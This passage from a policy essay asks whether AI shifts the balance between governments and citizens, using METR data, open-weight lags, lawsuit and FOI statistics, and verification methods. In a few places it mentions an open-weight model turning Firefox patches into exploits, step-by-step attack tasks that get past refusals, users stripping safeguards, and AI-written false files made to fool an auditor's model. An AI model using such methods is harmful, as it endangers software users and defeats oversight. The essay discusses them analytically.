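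According to Mozilla's analysis, the capability of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up within a year. That seems unlikely, since following a leader is easier than passing one, but the faster growth is a reason not to assume that the lag will stay fixed.

### What exactly is doubling?

The best-known figure for the doubling time comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long each task takes them, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish a two-hour task.

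In January METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days, or a little over four months, since 2023. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth on some abilities was still exponential and gives a doubling time of four months for the original measure. The first column of figures in the table is therefore closest to METR's measurements. At that rate, a lag of three to eight months would put the leader ahead by a factor of 1.7 to 4.

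That factor applies to the length of tasks, and it is hard to say what it means for anything else. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that AI ability has no proper scale like degrees for temperature, so "twice as capable" has no definite meaning. The doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect the leader's and the public's models alike, so it should mostly cancel out of the ratio.

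METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check nearly all the answers. METR warns that its human testers knew less about each task than someone who does it as a regular job, and that models do worse on messier work. The new tasks in the November update show this weakness. Models designed tests for METR's researchers to use, but the staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

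A ruler wants AI for different kinds of jobs, and the best model's lead over an ordinary one may depend on the job. Hacking is close to what METR measures, so a lead of two or three times is believable there. Advising a president on how to survive a scandal is more like judging philosophical arguments, so the lead there may be small or impossible to detect.

### A million copies against ten

Even if everybody had the same model on the same day, some could run far more of it than others. Suppose a government runs a million copies and a citizens' group runs ten. How much the extra copies help depends on how hard the problem is. If each copy has an independent chance p of solving it, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

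1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a problem is easy and p is one in two, ten copies succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, so the government gains almost nothing by running a million. If p is one in 10,000, ten copies have only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, while a million are practically certain to succeed. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, so in practice the million would do worse than this. They would still have a large advantage over ten in searching for a rare flaw in a bank's software or a single damaging sentence in an opponent's forty years of emails.

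Cheaper AI does not change this ratio. If the homeowner in Chicago spends $20 on her appeal and the county spends $200,000 on its defence, the county can buy 10,000 times as much AI analysis, and a 13-fold fall in price gives each of them 13 times as much as before. But cheaper AI can make $20 enough. The relevant facts about one house are limited, and once she can afford to find them, the county's other $199,980 is mostly wasted. The diffusion argument is therefore strongest in disputes of limited size, which include most disputes people have with their governments. It is much weaker in open-ended contests, where one side keeps finding new attacks for as long as it keeps paying.

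The public could pool its money. Ten thousand people giving $20 each would match the county's $200,000, and newspapers, unions and opposition parties exist partly to pool money in this way. Downs's argument about why few people bother to become informed applies to these groups too, but they only have to persuade people to pay, which is easier than persuading them to read a budget.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. For now, the few companies that own most of the hardware will rent it to both states and citizens.

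### What could stop the spread

The spread of AI to the public depends on a few companies' decisions to publish model weights, which they could reverse. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far behind as the best Chinese open-weight model. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, perhaps to charge for their models or because Beijing told them to, the lead of closed models over open ones would rise from a factor of about 1.7 to 2.7, assuming a four-month doubling time. Mozilla notes that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

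A company that kept its best model for its own staff, or for a government, would deny the public that model and also delay imitations of it. Developers often train a new model partly on the answers of a better one, but they can do this only if they can query the better model. This technique is called distillation, and thezvi thinks it contributed to Kimi K3.

Automated AI research could widen the lead fastest. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Suppose one developer's capability doubles every two months because its unreleased models do much of the research, while everyone else's doubles every four. If they start level, the leader is 8 times as capable as the others after one year and 64 times after two. The lag also grows, to six months after one year and twelve after two.

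There are reasons to doubt that this would last two years. The models' failure to design a useful test suggests that they can't yet do all of a researcher's job. New methods also leak when staff change employers, and rivals can use AI for research too. Some of the speed-up may already be included in METR's four-month figure. But this is the only case in which AI could spread to the public as usual and the public would still fall further behind every month.

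### Who actually uses it

Access to AI is also unequal within the public. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, warns that justice and self-government could go to whoever has the largest AI budget. He imagines a taqueria owner whose landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice and whose insurer used it to refuse her claim, while she has only a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges.

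The quality of the AI doesn't hold citizens back. Frazier cites a Stanford study in which law professors compared answers to difficult legal questions and preferred the AI's to those of other professors 75 per cent of the time. He has less evidence that unequal use of AI is already changing who wins in court. His figures on evictions and deportations are about human lawyers, though they show how much good representation can matter.

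Frazier wants Congress to give every American a monthly allowance of tokens to spend with any certified provider, paid for by a charge on frontier developers or from the fund that already subsidises broadband. This would help Maria more than another price cut, since she could afford to keep going after the fifth exchange. But it would be awkward in disputes with the government, which would decide which providers to certify. A tenant fighting the state's housing agency might prefer an open-weight model that she could use without government approval. Many people would also leave the allowance unspent unless someone showed them what to use it for.

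### When the state falls behind

The same features that make AI hard for a ruler to monopolise also make it hard to keep from criminals. Bullock and colleagues worry that private groups with very capable AI could become more powerful than the state and leave it unable to govern, which is the side of the narrow corridor where the state is too weak. Their concern covers the state's legitimacy as well as its ability to catch people. If private AI services settled disputes and protected property better than courts and police did, citizens might see less reason to obey or fund those institutions.

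Hacking provides the best current evidence. A fix for a flaw in the Firefox browser can appear in the public source code before users receive the update. Anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw and attack people who have not updated. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Safeguards do little to prevent this. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building an attack step by step. People who run the model on their own hardware can also remove its safeguards.

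The public's lag is useful for defending against hacking, because defenders can use the closed models first. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a head start for this reason. AISI estimates that the lag in hacking has shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7. This should reassure citizens who fear their government, but it also gives defenders less time, which is a problem for a hospital that takes half a year to update its computers.

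Legal uses of AI could also overwhelm a state. Suppose a country has three million homeowners and one in a hundred appeals a tax valuation each year, so the tax tribunal hears 30,000 cases. If AI makes appeals free and half of the homeowners appeal, the tribunal will receive 1.5 million. The tax office can use AI to respond, but the tribunal will still have the same number of judges. Dutch legislators faced a mild version of this problem with the agencies that filed automated objections, and they responded by making the business less profitable. A government facing fifty times as many appeals might charge high fees or let a machine decide, and either would hurt people whose homes really were overvalued.

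Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders get the same tools as attackers. This mostly holds for software, where AI can find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. It is weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did. The state also keeps some advantages that do not depend on having better AI. For example, a fraudster with a capable model still needs a bank account, which a court can freeze, and still lives somewhere police can reach him.

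A complete collapse of law enforcement therefore looks unlikely soon. It is easier to imagine a government becoming less able to control fraud and hacking. That government would have a popular argument for reading everyone's messages, which AI has already made affordable.

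## Can citizens check a state that can out-think them?

A citizen can sometimes check an answer that she could not have found herself. Suppose she wants the prime factors of 1,022,117. If she tries each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, she will find the first factor, 1,009, on her 169th division. If somebody tells her that the factors are 1,009 and 1,013, she can confirm it with one multiplication.

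The difference becomes enormous for large numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the method taught in schools takes about 90,000 small multiplications, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. Nobody has publicly factored the product of two primes that large. The number that Stephen Weis factored in September 2026 has only 270 digits, and anyone could check his answer on a laptop.

Computer-checked proofs do the same for mathematical arguments. The author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The reader does not have to trust the author, but she must still check that the theorem means what she thinks it means. Before a tax office could prove that its software followed the tax code, someone would have to translate the law into a formal language, and a lawyer might dispute the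 translation.

Some claims have no proof short enough to read, but a weak checker may still be able to test a much stronger expert by questioning him. Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced this idea, the interactive proof, in 1985. In a common illustration, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and an expert tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he is right every time. If he is bluffing he can only guess, and his chance of surviving 20 rounds is

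(1/2)²⁰, or less than one in a million.

She ends up almost certain that the difference exists, even though she cannot see it. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that this kind of questioning can settle a very wide range of problems, including who can force a win in some games far too long to play out. The expert in his proof may need more computing power than anyone has, but later versions of the method are practical enough that some cryptocurrencies use them.

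An auditor could test a government in a similar way. If a welfare agency says its secret model can spot fraud, she can mix 50 proven frauds with honest claims and see whether the model picks them out. She can do this without knowing how the model works, as long as the agency doesn't know which claims are fraudulent.

### Answers that nobody can test

These methods fail when the underlying data are secret or wrong. Sweden's clerks could have proved that they had added up the parish tables correctly, but the total would still have been too low if a priest had left people out. Modern cryptography lets an official prove that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data, but it cannot show that the data were accurate.

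Forecasts are harder still to check. If an intelligence agency tells parliament that an attack has a 70 per cent chance of happening and none comes, the agency may have been wrong or unlucky, or its warning may have deterred the attackers. One forecaster's 70 per cent predictions might come true 70 per cent of the time and another's only 60 per cent. Telling them apart takes roughly a hundred predictions, but a government may make only a few decisions about war in a decade.

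No test can settle whether a new road is worth losing a wood, because people who agree on all the facts may still want different things. A government with far better AI than its citizens have could be accurate about everything they can check and still mislead them by presenting a choice like this as the result of a calculation.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Most checks on government are less rigorous than a proof. People look for cases in which officials were wrong, and one clear case may be enough. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways for legislators to find them. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, such as a right to see documents or to sue, and steps in when somebody does. They thought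 legislators had good reason to prefer fire alarms, because patrols spend much of their time on decisions nobody objects to, while legislators who answer a complaint earn a voter's gratitude.

AI makes it far cheaper to inspect an agency's decisions. Suppose an agency decides a million benefit claims a year, each with a 5,000-word file. An auditor who spends 20 minutes on each file can read about 5,400 in a working year. At the 2025 price of Claude Haiku 4.5, a model could read every file and write a short note on each for about $8,000. Legislators could inspect every decision, provided the agency handed over the files and had not falsified them. But an agency with a better model than the auditor's could use it to write false files that the auditor's model would pass.

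AI also makes alarms easier to raise, but this makes each one less informative. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) revisited the two kinds of oversight in *Learning from Oversight*, asking what legislators learn from them. A complaint that took a minute to write is much weaker evidence that somebody cares about the matter than one that took a week, and an official who receives thousands of quick complaints may stop reading them.

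Figures from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, suggest that this has begun. Complaints rose by 54 per cent in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. The office attributes the rise partly to AI tools suggesting the Ombudsman to people looking for help. Inquiries rose only from 415 to 492. The office opened about one inquiry for every five complaints in 2024, but only one more for every 16 additional complaints in 2025. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* explains that most complaints fell outside the office's powers. Still, the 77 additional inquiries are a real gain, and a larger staff might have opened more.

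In England, complaints about councils rose by 33 per cent in 2025–26, to 27,625, and those about benefits and tax rose by 65 per cent, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* The ombudsman blames poor services and falling public confidence and does not mention AI. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum calls the evidence for AI's role in rising British complaints "circumstantial and anecdotal", but he would be surprised if AI had played no part, since popular chatbots readily explain how to complain and to whom.

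### Suing without a lawyer

The best evidence comes from American federal courts, which record whether each party has a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people without lawyers were involved in about 11 per cent of civil cases from 2005 to 2022, excluding prisoners' cases, and 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490, almost entirely because more people were suing without a lawyer. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not become rarer, so many of the additional litigants might not otherwise have sued.

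Everyone got chatbots at about the same time, so no study can compare courts with and without them. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) used prisoners as a comparison, since few of them can use a chatbot. Self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, many of them written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

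Shah and Levy found that self-represented plaintiffs clearly won under 1 per cent of cases that ended within 180 days, both before and after chatbots arrived. But settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and a settlement may give a plaintiff much of what she wanted. Dismissals by judges also doubled, so the mix of results hardly changed.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) is less encouraging. Among complaints not written on a court's form, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of those that looked AI-written and 53.6 per cent of the rest. Those that looked AI-written cited more law and came more often from people suing for the first time. The comparison may slightly understate how well AI-written complaints do, because the test is less likely to catch a chatbot's draft that someone has edited carefully. Still, the result fits other evidence. The law professors in Frazier's example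 preferred AI's answers on single questions, but the best model fully completed only about a quarter of the longer legal jobs in an October 2026 test cited by Zhang and colleagues.

Many of these lawsuits are against employers, lenders and other private parties. Shah and Levy warn that federal agencies could face a growing queue of AI-drafted cases over civil rights, immigration and benefits. Cohen-Sasson's figures support only part of this. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by 7.4 points in civil rights cases and 4.7 in tax cases, but it fell by 2.3 in Social Security cases and 3.7 in immigration cases. (A share can fall while the number of people rises, if cases with lawyers grow faster.)

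By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before chatbots. Each entry, whether a motion, a reply or a judge's order, takes somebody's time. Cases were not taking longer, but the courts had more work to do, and Congress has not greatly increased the number of federal trial judges since 1990.

### Invented cases and unanswered appeals

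Drivers in London have had more success than American plaintiffs. IBTimes UK's *Drivers Using AI to Beat Parking Fines Exposed* reports that adjudicators decided almost 43,200 appeals in a year, up nearly 24 per cent, and drivers won about 45 per cent of them. In more than half of those wins, the council did not contest the appeal, usually for lack of staff. Those drivers needed only to submit an appeal, which a chatbot makes easier. Nobody knows how many drivers used one, and the number of fines also rose by more than 13 per cent, which may explain some of the increase in appeals. The chief adjudicator complained that some appeals relied on invented cases.

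British tax tribunals have had the same trouble since at least 2023, when a woman appealing a penalty cited nine decisions that did not exist. Professionals make these mistakes too. ICAS's *AI at the tax tribunal* describes a 2026 appeal by Gary Elden, whose chartered accountants had summarised five cases in his favour. The tax authority argued that AI had produced the summaries and that they were inaccurate.

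Anyone can expose an invented case by looking up the citation, but exposing a misleading summary of a real case takes longer because somebody has to read the case. Either way, the person who should have checked has left the work to the tribunal. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Upper Tribunal reported a considerable increase in fictitious citations in late 2025. The tribunal changed its claim form so that lawyers must confirm that each case exists, can be found and supports their point.

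People without lawyers mostly get advice. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada, which hears benefit appeals, tells them that they are responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. According to ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI*, British judges have gone further and warned that public chatbots do not produce convincing legal reasoning. That warning is out of date for the best models, but people using free chatbots may still need it.

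### Objecting to the neighbours' new houses

English planning law lets residents object before a council approves a building. A service called Objector will read an application and write an objection for £45, and a rival charges £99. Objector's co-founder Hannah George told The Negotiator, in *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*, that it "levels the playing field" for people who cannot afford planning consultants.

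AI can also help one determined person overwhelm a planning office. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident in the Midlands who sent more than 500 apparently AI-written emails about one application, including an error-filled 160-page report on a 35-page transport statement. Another objector accidentally sent the council their whole conversation with ChatGPT.

Councils have begun to respond with AI. Planners in Greater Cambridge and the University of Liverpool built PlanAI, a language model trained on 15 years of local consultations. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) reports that PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes in a trial, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that councils in a later pilot found it useful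 for large volumes of responses but still wanted officers to check the results. The risk is that a summary of 500 emails leaves out the one sound point about drainage. Planners are supposed to weigh the points people raise rather than count letters, so that point matters even if only one person raised it.

The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, tried to improve the planning objections people write with chatbots before they send them. It wrote instructions for the chatbots, and councils can adapt these and put them on their websites. *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* asks for 800 to 1,000 words on an application, no invented law and no automated mass submissions, but chatbots are not obliged to comply.

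### Requests for information

People have also asked governments for more documents. British government departments received 46,545 freedom-of-information requests in 2025, up 21 per cent. Rosenbaum, in *Asking for more*, thinks AI was probably one cause, because chatbots suggest such requests and offer to draft them. The US Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published* shows that American federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, up 13.7 per cent, though that rise may have other causes.

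The British increase has since slowed. In the first three months of 2026, departments received only 2 per cent more requests than a year earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). Total requests across all the bodies it monitors fell by 10 per cent, mainly because fewer people asked the National Archives for old military records.

A longer freedom of information request is not necessarily a better one. In May, Britain's information regulator, the ICO, issued guidance to help officials handle AI-written requests that misquote the law or need clarifying (ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026)). Clarification also delays the answer, because it restarts the 20 working days that officials have to reply (mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026)). AI may be more useful after a refusal, since many people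 probably never knew they could ask for an internal review. When people did ask, British officials at least partly reversed their decisions 28 per cent of the time.

Governments can also respond by making requests harder. In September 2025 Australia's government introduced a bill to ban anonymous requests, charge new fees and widen the grounds for refusal. Ministers blamed AI and bots for flooding the system, but officials admitted that they could not tell whether any requests came from AI bots, according to Region (2025). The government dropped the bill in March 2026 after the opposition, the Greens and transparency groups fought it (InDaily Queensland, *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill*, 2026). British ministers have reportedly discussed refusing more requests on grounds of cost.

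### Investigators who show their work

Citizens do not always have to ask the state for information. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public photographs, videos and records, traced the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 to a Russian army brigade. A Dutch-led official investigation reached the same conclusion in 2018. Locating a photograph may take days, but a reader can check the match in a minute once an investigator has marked features such as a chimney or road sign on a satellite image. This is close to the factoring example, and it lets a small group contradict a government without asking anyone to take the group's word.

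AI now helps with the slow work of locating photographs. In June 2025 Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 travel photographs, and the best of them located the photographs more accurately than Google's image search. The models also gave confident wrong answers, which do little harm if investigators check each suggestion against the landmarks. AI can also fabricate photographs, which is a larger problem because investigators have to spend more of their time tracing a picture's source.

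### Better AI for the people who check

Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who has written about AI-enabled coups, wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, not just the executive, to have frontier AI. She told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and may not hold when a government has a vast AI workforce. She would also give the public AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, spread compute more widely, and make companies and governments disclose more about what their AI can do. She is unsure which of these should come first.

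The model itself is probably the easiest thing for a legislature to get. A committee can already buy Claude Fable 5.2 and could use it to estimate for itself what a service should cost, which Niskanen's hypothetical legislature never did. It would still need the department's files and enough compute to study them. A law could require that whenever an agency gets early access to a model, the legislature's auditors get access on the same day. Legislators would then also know which models the agency was using.

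Courts are a harder case. Shah and Levy report that interim guidance from 2024 bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. They suggest relaxing the ban or sending simple cases to a new lower court run mostly by AI. Either change would help courts handle the growing number of lawsuits. But if the judge and the government's lawyer rely on the same model, they may both miss the same mistake. A court would do better to use a model from a different supplier than the government's and let both sides see the AI output the judge received.

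Journalists need their AI to be private as much as they need it to be powerful, because a newspaper that pastes a leaked document into a commercial chatbot has shown it to another company. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, though it will be some months behind the leading commercial models. Public money for computing power would help, but ministers might then decide who counts as a journalist.

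None of this makes a parliament vote faster or gives a judge power over evidence she has never heard of. The proposal works best where a better-equipped checker can find something others can verify, such as a budget error or an illegal payment. It helps less with a secret forecast, because two strong models may give different estimates of the chance of war, and legislators would still have to choose between them.

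### Can the state lean on the adviser?

Citizens who use AI against their government usually depend on a company that the government can hurt. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's best models offline. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. This gives companies that want government contracts a reason to guess what officials will consider neutral. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents for his record on antisemitism.

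American law offers some protection. In 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress views they dislike. But a company that gives in quietly has no reason to sue, and its customers may never find out.

A chatbot's slant matters less when people can check its advice. If it tells the homeowner in Chicago that the county has recorded her house as having three bathrooms, she can count them. If it cites a statute, she can look it up. A slanted chatbot can do more damage by leaving things out. Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose by half in a year, partly because chatbots had begun to mention the office. A small change in training could reduce complaints by making chatbots mention it less, and people who had never heard of the office would not know that the advice had left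 it out.

Researchers could look for such gaps by giving many models the same problem and comparing the remedies in their answers. American and Chinese developers are unlikely to be under pressure from the same government. A model from either country may avoid subjects that embarrass its own government, so a citizen with a serious dispute would be wise to ask one from each country. Chinese citizens have less choice because the state vets public chatbots.

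Citizens who use AI to check the state may reveal their plans through their questions. Sam Altman pointed out in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection of conversations with a lawyer, so a court could order OpenAI to hand them over. Someone planning to sue a ministry could avoid this by running a model at home, though it would be a weaker one.

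## Would a gap in thinking ability be new in history?

If the homeowner in Chicago can't follow the county's tax model, she can hire a statistician about as clever as the one who built it. Some people who write about AI worry that citizens may one day have nobody like that to hire. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers and ruled have always drawn on the same range of human minds. One side might have more information, training or staff, but neither could reason in ways that the other could not learn to follow.
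2. AI can exceed that range.
3. A state could keep such AI to itself, or have far more of it than anyone else.
4. The gap in thinking ability between a state and its citizens could therefore become larger than any before it.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government presuppose "a rough cognitive comparability between governors and governed", and that nobody examined this assumption because it had always been true.

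Rost uses central banks to show why outsiders need to be able to judge decisions. Politicians let unelected economists set interest rates, but the bank publishes its minutes, its governor answers questions from legislators, and politicians can eventually appoint somebody else. Even if the minutes are impossible to understand, the other two checks still work, because a legislator with a few staff economists can tell whether inflation is on target and whether the governor's explanation makes sense. Rost argues that if an AI made the decisions and nobody else could judge its reasoning, all the checks would fail together, because each depends on an outsider who can judge.

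Rost writes about an AI that governs, rather than a ruler who has one. The result also follows partly from Rost's definitions, which count a gap as "radical" only once the overseers can no longer judge for themselves.

Others make bolder claims about power. Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought warn that a few people with sole use of the best AI could create "unprecedented power asymmetries". ECPS, a research centre on populism, interviewed Davidson. Its summary, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, describes perfectly obedient AI workers as allowing a centralisation "historically impossible under human bureaucratic systems". The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* makes a stronger claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI): "whoever controls ASI can defeat any opposition".

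### Was the state already superhuman?

On one view, states have been superhuman for centuries, and AI adds nothing new in kind. A citizen has never faced a king's mind alone, but thousands of officials who divide up the work and keep files for longer than anyone lives. The economist Glen Weyl said in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), "Superintelligence is already all around us: corporations, democracies, religions, cultures".

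*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) compares computers to two older systems that also find patterns no single person could. A bureaucracy does this by reducing a complicated world to entries on a form, a market by reducing it to prices, and a computer by reducing it to bits. People once found bureaucracies and markets artificial and alienating, but mostly got used to them. Danzig expects people to get used to intelligent machines too, though he notes that societies had centuries to learn to control the older systems and will have much less time with AI.

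But his inclusion of markets weakens the case for a superhuman state. A market also combines the knowledge of millions of people, most of whom do not work for the government. If collective intelligence counts, the public has had a good deal of it too.

The political scientist David Runciman makes the best-known comparison between states and thinking machines in *The Handover* (2023), which describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents that people built for their own convenience and then struggled to control. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a favourable review of the book, Smith thinks this history makes AI look "less radically new" than newspapers suggest.

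But Runciman does not think the state is cleverer than its citizens. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) called the state an "Artificiall Man" of greater size and strength than a natural one, but not of greater intelligence. Hobbes had lived through the English Civil War and thought crowds and parliaments were usually stupider than their members. On this reading, Runciman writes, the state outdoes us "not in the realm of thought but in the realm of consequences". An army can flatten a city, which no soldier could do alone, but it may not understand anything its soldiers don't.

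In Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, Steve Donoghue rejected the comparison with AI for the simpler reason that states and corporations "are composed of human beings and can't exist apart from them". This matters to citizens because an official who worked on a plan can explain it to a journalist, a judge or a new employer.

### How much better are a thousand heads?

In the AI safety video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles considers how far a group can out-think its members. A rocket company employs specialists in engines, aerodynamics and structures, so it can design a rocket that no single engineer could. The company knows about more subjects than any one person, but in each subject it is only about as good as its best engineer.

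Some tasks, such as thinking of a good strategy, are hard to divide, but a group can still ask everyone for an idea and choose the best. In Miles's simple model, the quality of one person's ideas averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of them score between 80 and 120. Standard statistics then give the expected score of the best idea in a group.

| People suggesting an idea | Expected score of the best one |
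|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 1 million | 197 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

(Miles's own simulation gave lower scores, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10. The returns diminish in much the same way.)

Weyl and Danzig have a point, since one person would match the thousand advisers' best idea only about once in 1,700 attempts. But a government that goes from a thousand advisers to a million gains only 32 points, and every idea still comes from a human being. The model also overstates how well groups perform, because it assumes that colleagues think independently and that the group always recognises the best idea. Miles's counterexample is move 37 by the program AlphaGo in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. A commentator took the move for a mistake, and a committee of human experts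 would almost certainly have voted it down, but it turned out to be more or less the winning move.

The same arithmetic applies to the public. If a government has 10,000 strategists and a million people outside it are thinking about the same problem, the public's best idea should score about 197 and the government's about 177. But the state's real strength has been organisation, and the public usually loses its advantage because its million people never compare ideas.

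A chess match in 1999 shows how well a crowd can do when its members discuss their ideas. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against more than 50,000 people who discussed each move online and then voted. He won after 62 moves. Miles takes this as evidence that groups cannot combine their intelligence well enough to beat one exceptional player. But Kasparov called it "the greatest game in the history of chess" in an interview quoted in *Kasparov versus the World* (Nielsen, 2007). Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, so the discussion clearly helped, though not enough to beat him.

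Outsiders have also reproduced some of the most ambitious thinking that any state has paid for. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the first atomic bombs. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to the secrets to design a nuclear weapon from published sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory judged workable. They had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, and they did not have to make the uranium or plutonium. But the state's lead in this case consisted of factories, money and secrecy, and a few clever people could work out the reasoning for themselves.

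Human organisations are also slow. Miles points out that a company can do more work in a week by adding people, but it can't react faster than the people in it. He thinks this is a large part of why governments can control companies, and it has presumably helped citizens control governments. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* asks whether control mechanisms have to limit how well a group thinks. Separate courts, parliaments and ministries do make a state slower to carry out a clever plan, which is part of their purpose.

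### Past the human range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways of being superintelligent: thinking faster, combining many minds and having a better mind. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, companies come closest to the second kind, but only in a limited sense. Much the same is true of states, though AI could add faster and better thinking.

It already has speed, which accounted for much of the AI's lead over elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and his colleagues.

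Quality is harder to establish. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), sets a standard for superintelligence high enough to exclude the states and companies Weyl had in mind. In virtually every subject people care about, a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and work at least ten times as fast. With 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of skilled work in a year or less. No AI on sale in late 2026 meets that standard.

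In some parts of mathematics, though, AI has gone beyond what people had achieved. The results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force, can break down in a finite time. They also include a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of the speed-up from quantum computers. In medicine, groups of AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and hold tournaments to select the best proposals. This is weaker evidence of superhuman ability, because people still have to test the drugs on cells and then on patients.

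The same generation of systems is weak at the messier kinds of judgement that METR tested in November. Rulers need this judgement at least as often as they need mathematics.

Even the mathematical results do not show that AI reasons in ways people cannot follow. Rost distinguishes reasoning that outsiders cannot see from reasoning that they could not understand if they saw it. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limits. Its developer kept the formula as a trade secret, but any competent statistician could have understood it, so disclosing it would have solved the problem.

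Disclosure also works for a proof found by AI. Mathematicians failed to find the proof themselves, but once it is published they can check it and, with effort, learn from it. AI has therefore surpassed humans at finding some answers, but there is little evidence that it reasons in ways humans can't understand. A political strategy could cause trouble even if people understood it, because citizens might understand every step of a plan to weaken the courts and still be unable to tell, until it was too late, that the plan would work.

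### More of the same AI, or a better one

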